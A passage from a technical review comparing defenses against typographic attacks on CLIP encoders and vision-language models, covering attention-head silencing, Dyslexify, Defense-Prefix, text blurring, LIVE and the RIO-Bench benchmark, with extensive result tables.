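In this invented example, a selected head has $\mu$ = 4.0 and $\sigma$ = 0.8 on clean images. With $\theta$ = 1, the program silences the head when its value exceeds 4.8.

| Image | Output length | Standard deviations above average | $\theta$ = 1 | $\theta$ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, no text | 4.3 | 0.375 | On | Silenced |
| Dog with a large "pizza" sign | 5.6 | 2.0 | Silenced | Silenced |
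| Dog with a small, faint "pizza" note | 4.6 | 0.75 | On | Silenced |
| Dog in front of a striped fence | 5.0 | 1.25 | Silenced | Silenced |

The higher threshold keeps the head active for the ordinary dog picture but misses the faint note. It also silences the head for the fence, because the gate responds to any strong output, whether or not text caused it. The lower threshold catches the faint note but silences the head on more clean images.

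The text-detecting head that Hufe and colleagues examined in ViT-B is independent evidence for a gate. The watermarks they found in supposedly clean photographs could slightly raise $\mu$ and $\sigma$ when a defender calibrates the gate on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues chose $\theta$ separately for each encoder and each way of selecting heads. They tried seven values from 0.25 to 3 and kept the one with the highest object accuracy on half of ImageNet-100-Text-D, so this step uses labeled attack images. The best value was 0.25 in four of the ten cases. If output lengths on clean images follow a normal distribution, $\theta$ = 0.25 silences each selected head on about 40% of clean images, compared with 16% at $\theta$ = 1 and 7% at $\theta$ = 1.5. The lower settings therefore probably silence heads on many images that contain no text.

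The gate adds almost no computation, because the encoder already calculates the head's output. The group also tried a finer gate that checked individual patches for text, using one average text direction per head, but it did not recover accuracy on attacked images. Different words activate different features, so the average direction is a poor match for any particular word.

### How much accuracy comes back

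The table shows the change in object accuracy, in percentage points, when heads are chosen by clarity. In each cell, the first number is for silencing those heads on every image, and the second is for using the gate.

| Encoder | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +9.7 / +9.9 | +40.0 / +38.8 | +8.2 / +8.2 | +18.6 / +17.6 | −0.4 / −0.3 |
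| ViT-L/14 | +11.6 / +10.1 | +23.8 / +21.2 | +6.4 / +4.5 | +14.6 / +14.9 | −0.3 / −0.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | +21.8 / +18.3 | +46.9 / +38.1 | +25.5 / +20.9 | +23.3 / +20.9 | −0.5 / +0.1 |
| ViT-g/14 | +17.0 / +14.8 | +32.5 / +25.6 | +18.2 / +17.3 | +18.5 / +17.6 | −0.8 / −0.1 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +13.8 / +9.6 | +40.6 / +31.9 | +20.9 / +15.5 | +12.8 / +14.6 | −3.3 / −0.4 |

Object accuracy rose most for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, from 39.4% to 86.2%, a gain of 46.9 points (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 54.4 points). The July method reached 82.2% with the same encoder but started from an undefended score of 46.1%, so the two methods' final scores differ less than their gains. Of the 20 gains from silencing clarity-selected heads on every attacked image, all but the one for ViT-L/14 on the small PAINT set remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

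On bigG, silencing the heads on every image lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, and the gate reduced the loss to 0.4 points. (In a separate test on half of the images, the losses were 2.9 and 0.4 points.) The paper describes gating as causing no loss of clean accuracy, but the 95% interval for the remaining loss is 0.1 to 0.7 points. When bigG's heads were selected by text attribution instead, silencing them without a gate lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.6 points. The 3.3-point loss therefore came partly from choosing heads that also help with object recognition.

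The gate usually reduces protection somewhat. On Disentangling, ViT-H/14's gain fell by almost nine points, probably because some notes weren't prominent enough to trigger the gate. On ImageNet-100-Text-D, however, bigG did slightly better with the gate. Leaving a head on when it isn't reading text can help the model recognize the object.

A shop sign should trigger the gate as readily as an attack does, so gating doesn't preserve the ability to read. It mainly helps with pictures that contain no writing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that silencing these heads sacrifices legitimate reading, but they did not measure how much.

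### Do learned dictionaries beat random directions?

For text attribution, the learned dictionaries made almost no difference. Both papers test the same five encoders on ImageNet-100-Text-D, which the July paper calls IN-100-Text. The table gives object accuracy without the gate.

| Encoder | No defense | Text attribution, random directions | Text attribution, learned directions | Clarity, learned directions |
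|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 54.6% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 58.2% | 74.9% | 74.2% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 56.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| ViT-g/14 | 56.9% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 62.4% | 80.6% | 80.3% | 75.2% |

A similar result from language models makes this less surprising. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with feature directions or activation patterns kept at or near random values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model (0.73 compared with 0.72). Only one part of each autoencoder was random, and the rest could adapt to it. The July method has no trained part, but its task is easier because it only has to rank heads.

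In the November paper, Liu and colleagues also tested whether each head needs its own dictionary. They trained undivided dictionaries, like those Kissane and colleagues used, with the same number of features and the same training data, and assigned each feature to the head that contributed most to it. They also ranked heads directly by the gradient of their output, with no dictionary. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the heads' actual importance.

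| How heads are ranked | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, one dictionary per head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text attribution, undivided dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ranking, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Clarity, one dictionary per head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity, undivided dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 |

With text attribution, dividing the dictionary brought no advantage. Silencing the heads chosen from undivided dictionaries recovered about two points more accuracy, and undivided dictionaries also predicted the attention output more accurately. Divided dictionaries do give clearer features. In an undivided dictionary, a feature can combine an object signal from one head with a text signal from another, so it activates on a mixture of pictures and its score describes neither head. Separate dictionaries are therefore worth training mainly when a defender wants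 to avoid pasted text altogether, since a defender willing to paste words onto a thousand photographs can skip dictionary training.

### Random heads and new training runs

Silencing any group of late heads might weaken an attack, whether or not those heads read text. To test this, Liu and colleagues drew twenty random sets of heads for each encoder. Each set had the same number of heads as the set chosen by clarity and came from the same late layers. The changes below are in percentage points, and the attacked images are from ImageNet-100-Text-D.

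| Encoder | Attacked, chosen heads | Attacked, random sets: average | Attacked, random sets: best | Clean, random sets: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −8.9 |

The chosen heads beat all twenty random sets on every encoder, though on bigG the margin over the best random set was only 0.2 points, or about ten images. Silencing random sets also lowered accuracy on clean images much more, by up to 62 points on ViT-B/16. The best random sets probably included several text-reading heads by chance.

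A dictionary's features can change from one training run to the next, so the selected heads might change too. The group retrained ViT-B/16's late dictionaries with two new random seeds. The three clarity rankings had pairwise correlations of at least 0.989, and the selected heads were the same each time. This is strong evidence that the selection is stable for ViT-B/16, but the paper reports no such test for the larger CLIP encoders.

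### When the scoring images repeat the same words

The Clarity Score relies on CLIP giving dissimilar embeddings to pictures with text in them. This fails if the pictures contain the same word, because CLIP reads the word and places their embeddings close together. A text feature can then appear as coherent as a feature for cats.

Liu and colleagues tested this by adding different material to the same 2,500 scoring images. They also measured image similarity with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions. The table gives the rank correlation between clarity and each head's importance.

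| Added to the scoring images | CLIP similarity, ViT-B/16 | CLIP similarity, ViT-H/14 | DINOv2 similarity, ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 similarity, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.611 | 0.280 | 0.522 | 0.206 |
| One repeated word | 0.479 | 0.135 | 0.590 | 0.230 |
| Five different words | 0.166 | 0.000 | 0.592 | 0.284 |
| 100 different words | 0.329 | 0.190 | 0.480 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.313 |
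| Overlay without text | 0.610 | 0.251 | 0.555 | 0.177 |

With five words, clarity became useless on ViT-H/14. Text features can then sort the images by word, so they look coherent while other features don't. One repeated word did less damage, perhaps because it made all the images more alike and left the ranking of heads partly intact. Even 100 words were too few to avoid the problem in a collection of this size.

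An attacker can't easily exploit this weakness, because the defender chooses the scoring images. A defender could still trigger it by accident, for example if a company's product photographs all carry the same watermark. Measuring similarity with DINOv2 largely solves the problem, because DINOv2 was trained without captions that could teach it to match pictures of the same word. However, it ranked heads slightly less well than CLIP on images without added text.

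## How much attack success is removed, and what does it cost?

Among broadly tested defenses, the strongest remove somewhat more than half of the attack's success and lower clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The head-silencing method that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026 cut the text confusion rate on RTA-100 from 38.0% to 17.4%, averaged over five encoders. Wherever the loss of reading ability has been measured, it is much larger than the loss of clean accuracy, but nobody has measured it for most of the defenses.

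### Four defenses on the same encoders

The November 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues has the widest comparison. They ran the released code for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on the same five encoders as their own two label-free methods, which select heads by clarity and by text attribution. The table gives object accuracy averaged over the encoders. For these results, both label-free methods silence the selected heads on every image, without the gate.

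| Defense | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

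All four defenses help on all four attack sets. The label-free selections lead clearly on Disentangling and by several points on RTA-100 and ImageNet-100-Text-D. On PAINT, the three methods that silence heads are within 0.7 points of each other, a difference of less than one photograph per encoder.

Dyslexify's published scores (Hufe et al.) are higher than those in these re-runs. They average 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT, and the PAINT average is higher than any in the table. The original work used far more images to find the heads, so part of the label-free lead comes from the small data budget in the re-runs. On Disentangling, clarity is still almost 12 points ahead of Dyslexify's published score.

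The differences in clean accuracy are small. A gap of 0.1 points is five images out of 5,000, and most of the one-point loss under clarity selection comes from bigG. With the gate, clarity selection matches Defense-Prefix on clean images (81.4%) and scores higher on every attack set, by 0.6 points on PAINT and by 4 to 9 points on the others.

### The best defense depends on the encoder

The averages hide large differences between encoders. This table shows which of the four defenses scored highest in each case.

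| Encoder | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Text attribution, 68.7% | Text attribution, 86.9% | Text attribution, 70.9% | Text attribution, 74.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | Dyslexify, 69.3% | Defense-Prefix, 77.2% | Dyslexify, 79.6% | Dyslexify, 75.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | Text attribution, 75.6% | Clarity, 86.2% | Text attribution, 78.2% | Clarity, 79.9% |
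| ViT-g/14 | Clarity, 67.2% | Clarity, 86.2% | Dyslexify, 74.8% | Text attribution, 75.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | Text attribution, 75.8% | Clarity, 83.1% | Clarity, 70.9% | Text attribution, 80.3% |

One of the two label-free selections scores highest in 15 of the 20 cases, but neither does on ViT-L/14. On that model, Dyslexify scores 79.6% on PAINT, compared with 71.8% for the prefix and 67.3% and 65.5% for the label-free selections, but it comes last on Disentangling with 60.6%, almost 17 points behind the prefix. The choice of defense hardly matters on ViT-B/16, where all four score within about four points of each other on every set except ImageNet-100-Text-D, where the prefix trails by a little more. On ViT-H/14, the better label-free selection beats both older defenses by at least nine points on every set.

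Hufe and colleagues ran their own comparison of Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix on a ViT-L and found the same split.

| Test | Undefended | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Clean ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Clean Food-101 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Clean Aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

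Across the three sets of photographs combined, Dyslexify labeled 903 of 1,290 correctly, the prefix 850 and the undefended model 703. Dyslexify leads only because RTA-100 is so much larger than Disentangling. Neither paper explains why the prefix does so well on Disentangling with this encoder. The effect doesn't carry over to bigger encoders. With bigG, the prefix scored only 50.0% on the same photographs.

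Someone choosing a defense for a particular encoder would do better to test two or three candidates on it than to pick the method with the highest average.

### How firm are these numbers?

Liu and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for their own gains over the undefended model. The intervals extend about 1 point either way on ImageNet-100-Text-D, 2 or 3 on RTA-100, 7 on Disentangling and as much as 9 on PAINT. On ViT-L/14, for example, text attribution gained 4.5 points on PAINT, with an interval from −4.5 to +13.6. The paper doesn't give intervals for the difference between two defenses, which are needed to rank defenses. Averaging over five encoders reduces the uncertainty less than averaging five independent results would, because all five are tested on the same photographs.

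The two papers by Liu and colleagues also report different re-run scores for Dyslexify on ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14, though their scores match on three other encoders. On ViT-g/14, Dyslexify's score drops from 67.0% in the July paper to 59.9% in the November paper on RTA-100, and from 75.6% to 64.4% on Disentangling. With the July score, the label-free method's lead over Dyslexify on RTA-100 would shrink from about seven points to 0.2. The November paper doesn't explain the change.

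Another problem is that the rows of the November comparison seem to use different sets of photographs. On Disentangling, the scores for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are consistent with a test set of 180 images, while those for the undefended model and the label-free selections are consistent with 160. In July, Liu and colleagues reported scores for the undefended model that are consistent with 180, so the contribution of the other 20 images can be calculated. On each of the five encoders, the undefended model got 19 or 20 more photographs right in July than in November.

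The set has 20 objects and eight attack words, which makes 160 combinations, so the remaining 20 photographs probably show each object without a misleading word. A model that attacks fool about half the time wouldn't get almost all of those 20 right if they were attacked too. If so, the scores for the prefix and Dyslexify include 20 easy images that the scores for the label-free selections don't. Leaving those images out would lower the prefix's average from 67.8% to about 64% and Dyslexify's from 63.7% to about 59%, which would make the label-free lead on Disentangling even larger than it is in the table.

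PAINT has a similar mismatch, with 103 images in some rows and 110 in others, but it barely changes the undefended scores.

The July comparison is a useful check because it seems to use the same photographs for every method. Text attribution with random directions averages 71.7% on RTA-100, 78.7% on Disentangling, 74.7% on PAINT and 77.0% on ImageNet-100-Text-D. These averages are higher than those of the prefix, the re-run of Dyslexify and Dyslexify's published results on every set where scores exist. The general ranking of the methods therefore looks sound, but the group that ran both comparisons also designed the winning methods, and nobody else has yet repeated the comparisons.

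### How often does the written word still win?

The July paper also gives text confusion rates, which measure attack success directly. The table shows these rates before and after silencing the heads chosen by text attribution with random directions.

| Encoder | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 30.8% → 12.6% | 44.4% → 11.7% | 33.0% → 16.5% | 33.0% → 7.1% |
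| ViT-L/14 | 39.0% → 21.2% | 47.8% → 31.1% | 33.0% → 22.3% | 32.9% → 12.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 42.0% → 14.4% | 53.3% → 17.2% | 46.6% → 14.6% | 36.9% → 9.5% |
| ViT-g/14 | 45.8% → 23.4% | 41.1% → 17.8% | 39.8% → 18.4% | 36.4% → 12.7% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 32.5% → 15.3% | 51.1% → 26.7% | 38.8% → 10.7% | 31.0% → 8.9% |
| Average | 38.0% → 17.4% | 47.5% → 20.9% | 38.2% → 16.5% | 34.0% → 10.1% |

The defense removes 54 to 57% of attack success on the three sets of photographs and 70% on ImageNet-100-Text-D. Even on ViT-H/14, which has the largest drop on RTA-100, one attack in seven still works. On ViT-L/14, almost a third of the Disentangling photographs are still classified as the label on the note, or about 35% if 20 of those photographs carry no attack and are excluded.

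These leftover cases show that the written word still strongly influences the defended models. On ImageNet-100-Text-D, the models mislabel 23% of images. If those errors were spread randomly over the 99 wrong classes, the models would choose the written word for about 0.2% of all images, but they choose it for 10.1%.

Silencing more heads brings diminishing returns. On ViT-H/14, Liu and colleagues found that the text confusion rate on RTA-100 fell from 27.1% with 4 heads silenced to 15.4% with 15, but only to 14.0% with 24. The remaining text information must reach the class token through lower-scoring heads, earlier layers that the method doesn't search, or the MLPs.

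Most of the attacks prevented by silencing heads turn into correct answers. On RTA-100, text confusion fell by 20.6 points on average and object accuracy rose by 16.6. The circuit-based edit by Żukowska and colleagues stopped nearly all attacks, but it often left the model with a label that was neither the object nor the word. Their edit might be preferable for a defender who only needs to stop an attacker from choosing the label, but silencing heads looks better if the label must also be correct, though the two groups used different encoders and images.

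No comparable table exists for the other defenses. Hufe and colleagues report object accuracy but not text confusion for Dyslexify, and Azuma and Matsui do the same for the prefix.

### Where do the projection and weight patching stand?

No single test compares the newer defenses with either the learned projection or the weight-patching method PAINT. The closest link is Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui compared with both of those methods on ViT-B/32. On handwritten notes, Defense-Prefix beat PAINT and tied with the projection, but lost much less clean accuracy than the projection did.

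This result and the newer ones are too weakly linked to rank silencing heads above the prefix and the prefix above the projection. The prefix's gain on Disentangling ranges from 32 points on one encoder to less than 2 on another, so a method that ties with the prefix on ViT-B/32 could be well ahead of it or behind it on ViT-H/14.

Several groups pasted wrong class names onto Food-101 images, which allows a rougher comparison. On an OpenCLIP ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues' Dyslexify raised accuracy on the attacked images from 55.6% to 78.3%, recovering 75% of the accuracy lost to the attack. On OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the prefix recovered about 41%, and the projection lowered accuracy further. The encoders and the details of the pasted text differ, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference between the methods. Dyslexify recovered about the same share on ViT-L, ViT-H and bigG, and about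 half on ViT-G, so the heads it selects also work for classes that weren't used to select them.

### Blurring the text first

A simple alternative is to blur any text in the image before passing it to CLIP. Hufe and colleagues tried this at a reviewer's request, and it beat Dyslexify. They ran the open-source text detector PaddleOCR on each image and applied a heavy Gaussian blur inside every box it found. The table gives object accuracy on ImageNet-100-typo.

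| Encoder | Undefended | Blur | Dyslexify | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94% | 68.52% | 66.84% | 67.86% |
| ViT-L | 51.90% | 75.12% | 72.22% | 74.30% |
| ViT-H | 54.08% | 79.98% | 75.34% | 80.00% |
| ViT-G | 46.70% | 79.56% | 68.76% | 78.48% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90% | 80.84% | 78.64% | 80.52% |

Blurring outperforms Dyslexify at every model size, by 1.7 points on ViT-B and 10.8 on ViT-G. It recovers 79 to 90% of the accuracy lost to the pasted words, compared with 60 to 73% for Dyslexify. Blurring changes accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. Adding Dyslexify to the blur doesn't help, because once the letters are gone, switching off the text-reading heads only removes whatever else those heads did. The combination does slightly worse than blurring alone on four encoders and gets one more image right on ViT-H.

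This test should also have suited Dyslexify, because its heads are selected partly by their effect on this kind of attack. The pseudocode in its ICLR version adds a check that skips any head whose removal doesn't raise accuracy on the attacked training images of ImageNet-100-typo.

Hufe and colleagues reply that the text detector has to run on every image, whereas the search for heads happens once and the defended encoder then runs at its normal speed. They also argue that blurring doesn't help explain how the model works. The time saved matters for a service that embeds millions of images a day, but the paper doesn't report how long the detector takes, so a reader can't tell whether the saving is worth several points of accuracy. Understanding the model better is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't give a user a reason to choose Dyslexify.

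Blurring has been tested only on pasted words in three common fonts, which a text detector should find easily. Handwritten notes, neon signs or engraved plates could be harder, and the group didn't run the blur on the photographs of real notes. Blurring would also obscure a product's real label, which can help to identify the product. Still, the November comparison ranks Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and the label-free selections against each other but leaves out blurring, which needs no access to the model's internals. Nobody has run the blur on RTA-100 or ImageNet-100-Text-D, so it isn't clear that any of the four beats it there.

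### What happens to reading?

Dyslexify removes a large part of CLIP's reading ability, though the amount varies by encoder. Hufe and colleagues measured this on IIIT5K, the set of word images. The right-hand column repeats the gain in object accuracy on ImageNet-100-typo for comparison.

| Encoder | Reading, 50 candidates | Reading, 1,000 candidates | Gain on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% → 25.0% | 29.2% → 11.4% | 19.9 points |
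| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 35.8% → 15.3% | 20.3 points |
| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 35.0% → 26.4% | 21.3 points |
| ViT-G | 65.1% → 51.4% | 37.3% → 27.3% | 22.1 points |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 45.1% → 29.4% | 16.7 points |

The drops range from 8.6 to 30.5 points. ViT-B loses more than half of the words it could read, while ViT-H loses about a fifth with the short list and a quarter with the long one. Both gain about the same on attacked images, so ViT-B's larger reading loss doesn't give it more protection. A possible explanation, which the data don't test, is that larger encoders have more ways to pass information about letters to the class token, and some of these matter more for a cropped word that fills the picture than for a word beside an object.

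The defended models can still read. On IIIT5K, the three largest encoders still pick the correct word from 50 candidates more than 50% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. This fits with the attacks that still succeed, since an encoder that can read many of these words can still be misled by some of them.

The "forget to spell" projection almost eliminated CLIP's ability to match pictures of words to their text, with Materzyńska and colleagues measuring a 0.09% success rate on nonsense strings. Yet on many datasets the projection protects object recognition less well than the prefix does, so removing almost all reading ability at the output doesn't guarantee strong protection.

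The group tested IIIT5K only with the "learn to spell" matrix, the opposite of the defensive one. With 128 of the 512 dimensions, that matrix read 67.67% of the words when given 1,000 candidates, against 69.43% for the full embedding. When the candidates were all 1,772 different words in the dataset, it read 63.20%, against 63.00% for the full embedding. With 64 dimensions, it lost about five points on the first test and two on the second. So a quarter of the embedding holds nearly everything CLIP needs for this task, but these scores don't measure what the defensive projection loses.

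The full embedding's 69.43% reading score comes from OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Before any defense, the OpenCLIP ViT-B that Hufe and colleagues tested scored only 29.2% with the same number of candidates. Differences in training data, prompts or word lists could contribute to the gap, so comparing reading scores across papers is as risky as comparing attack scores.

It is unknown how much the other defenses impair reading. Liu and colleagues leave this measurement to future work for their label-free selections, although their code could run such a test. Those selections suppress text more strongly than the Dyslexify re-runs on most encoders, so they may well impair reading more, but the comparison of ViT-B with ViT-H is a reason not to assume this. A ranking that also included reading ability could be quite different from the one above.

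The loss matters less if a user can undo it for a single request. The prefix and the projection leave the original image embedding available, so a program can search for objects with the defense and for words without it. Blurring also allows this if the program keeps the original picture. With Dyslexify or the label-free selections, the program would have to run the encoder a second time with the heads switched on, or store two embeddings per image. PAINT would require the same, plus a second copy of the encoder.

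### Encoders that read on request

Another approach is to train an encoder that reads text only when the user asks it to. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* presents LIVE, an encoder that takes an image and a question together. A frozen text encoder turns the question into a vector, and a single linear layer converts that vector into extra tokens. The vision transformer processes these tokens alongside the patch tokens, so the image embedding depends on the question.

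Training uses about 16.4 million combinations of an image, a question and an answer, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for photographs from ImageNet. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ with its question, and $a_j$ the text embedding of answer $j$. With $y_{ij}=1$ if the two belong together and $-1$ if they don't, training minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_{ij}(t\,z_i\cdot a_j+b)}}$$

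where $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The loss is small when matching pairs have a high similarity and other pairs a low one. Because the same photograph appears with several questions that have different answers, one fixed embedding per image can't satisfy all of them, and the encoder has to make use of the question. When the researchers replaced the specific questions with "Caption the image," accuracy on a question-answering benchmark called GQA fell from 67.4% to 13.1%.

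The paper includes a version of the apple with the "iPod" label. The question token attended to the label when the question was about the text, and to the apple when it was about the fruit.

LIVE was tested on ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong class printed on them. When asked to read, it named the written word on 38.99% of the pictures, compared with 10.48% for the ordinary SigLIP 2 encoder it started from. When asked "Ignoring text, what is the object?", it named the object on 51.48%, compared with 48.31% for the ordinary encoder. The instructions therefore improve reading by about 28.5 percentage points but resistance to attacks by only about 3.2. Silencing heads improves resistance far more on ImageNet-100-typo, although the two tests aren't the same.

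LIVE also lowers clean accuracy. A SigLIP version scored 49.32% on ordinary ImageNet classification without an instruction and 68.18% with "Classify the main object," the best of the instructions that Gemini proposed. This dependence on wording is awkward for a defense, because the user has to find the right phrase for each task. A lower clean score may also partly explain why LIVE finishes only three points ahead of the ordinary encoder on attacked pictures, even if the printed word reduces its accuracy less.

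Training LIVE used 256 cores of Google's TPUv3 machine-learning chips, far more hardware than any search for attention heads needs. A stored LIVE embedding is also useful only for the question used to produce it, so a company that wants to search its photographs by both object and lettering has to run the encoder twice on each one.

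## Do these defenses carry over to larger systems and unfamiliar text?

Silencing text-reading heads helps large vision-language models (LVLMs) far less than it helps CLIP. On a benchmark of attacked images, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 by one or two percentage points and barely changed that of InternVL3.5. Systems that compare CLIP embeddings directly should benefit more, but a 2026 study that attacked a simulated household robot of this kind did not test any encoder defense.

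### The patches still carry the word

An LVLM usually passes all the patch tokens through a small adapter network to a language model, which processes them together with the user's question.

Dyslexify directly changes only the class token, so the language model receives almost the same patch tokens as before. The patch tokens can change slightly because they may copy information from the altered class token in later layers. Redirecting the class token's attention onto itself has the same limitation, and many LVLM encoders have no class token.

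A head normally adds a vector $o_i$ to every token $i$. The defense for classification changes this vector only for the class token. For LVLMs, Liu and colleagues instead set a selected head's whole output to zero, so $o_i=0$ for every $i$. For an apple with an "iPod" note, one selected head would add the following in its own layer:

| Token | Intact head | Class-token attention redirected | Whole output zeroed |
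|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Mostly information about the note | Information from the class token only | Nothing |
| Patch on the note | A mixture from several tokens | The same mixture | Nothing |
| Patch on the apple | A mixture that may include the note | The same mixture | Nothing |

Zeroing the head stops it from spreading text information to other patches, but it doesn't erase what a patch already contains. The tokens on the note can carry information about its letters before the late heads run. Zeroing also removes anything else the head contributed.

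Finding the heads is also harder, because the text attribution score measures what a head sends to one token. In their July paper, Liu and colleagues used the first visual token, in the top-left corner, in place of the class token. They reasoned that vision transformers often reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, but they did not test whether this patch does this in each encoder.

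### A benchmark for reading and ignoring

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, which tests whether an LVLM can ignore text when asked about an object and read it when asked about the text. The benchmark builds on TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the writing in them, and uses object labels from another project to add an object question to each photograph. The validation set has 3,166 photographs, each in clean and attacked versions.

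The object question gives four options for what is in the picture. For the attack, a program prints one of the three wrong options on the image, away from any existing text. In one example, "Remote Control" is printed on a photograph of a computer monitor. The easy, medium and hard versions use words increasingly close in meaning to the true object. For the text questions, a language model supplies a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" for a sign that reads "Stop".

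In both of their 2026 papers, Liu and colleagues tested their defense on the object questions. For the November paper, they trained dictionaries on each LVLM's own vision encoder and scored the heads on RIO-Bench images. The table averages results over the easy, medium and hard attacks and gives gains in percentage points.

| Model | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Gain, July | Gain, November |
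|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | – | 63.0% | +1.0 | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9% | 70.1% | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 83.7% | 65.0% | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7% | 44.3% | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6% | 48.2% | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 92.0% | 46.2% | – | −0.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 58.2% | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0% | 53.1% | 0.0 | +0.1 |

For Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, the defense recovered between 3% and 10% of the accuracy lost to the attack, while the July method recovered about 81% for CLIP encoders on ImageNet-100-Text-D. Clean accuracy barely changed. Neither paper tested the defended LVLMs on RIO-Bench's text questions, so how the defense affects their ability to read text is unknown.

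Silencing the heads gives Qwen3-VL 8B a small gain. In a repeat run, it produced 185 more correct answers out of 9,498, far more than chance would explain. Gemma 3 12B's gain was less consistent. On the hard attacks, it was 1.4 points in the first run and 0.25 points, or eight images, in the repeat.

Liu and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of random heads from the same layers of Gemma 3 12B.

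| Images | No defense | Chosen heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Medium attacks | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Hard attacks | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |
| Clean | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.3% |

Random heads did about as well as the chosen heads on the easy and medium attacks, but the chosen heads did better on the hard ones, by 28 images. Because each row has only one random draw, Liu and colleagues claim no advantage for their selection in LVLMs. The defended model still picked the written word on 47 to 52% of attacked images, and these made up almost all of its errors.

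### Why does the effect shrink?

No experiment has isolated the cause. Liu and colleagues changed the encoders, the intervention and the task at the same time. A direct test would disable the same attention heads in one CLIP encoder and measure the effect both with CLIP's own labels and with an LVLM built on that encoder.

Waseda and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, although they fine-tuned models instead of silencing heads. They trained LVLMs on 16,000 attacked examples, half with questions about objects and half with questions about text, and varied which part of the model they trained. LLaVA-1.5 7B is an older LVLM with a CLIP encoder.

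| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5 7B, attacked objects | LLaVA-1.5 7B, clean text questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, attacked objects | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, clean text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 49.5% | 65.9% | 84.6% |
| Vision encoder | 83.8% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 84.6% |
| Language model | 97.8% | 50.5% | 98.5% | 83.2% |
| Both | 97.9% | 53.3% | 98.5% | 84.3% |

Training the language model alone worked almost as well as training both parts, so the language model can learn to ignore a word that the encoder still passes on. Waseda and colleagues conclude that when an LVLM uses text depends mainly on its language model, and that suppressing text in the encoder is incompatible with LVLMs that need to read. The encoders in these models process an image without the question, so they can't keep the text for one question and discard it for another.

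Changes to the encoder can recover more than one or two points. Encoder-only training recovered about half of LLaVA's loss, though LLaVA's score on text questions fell by almost eight points. The Qwen2.5-VL result is weaker evidence of what encoder changes can achieve, because the training seems to have barely changed that encoder. The model's clean object score and both text scores matched those of the untrained model to the decimal.

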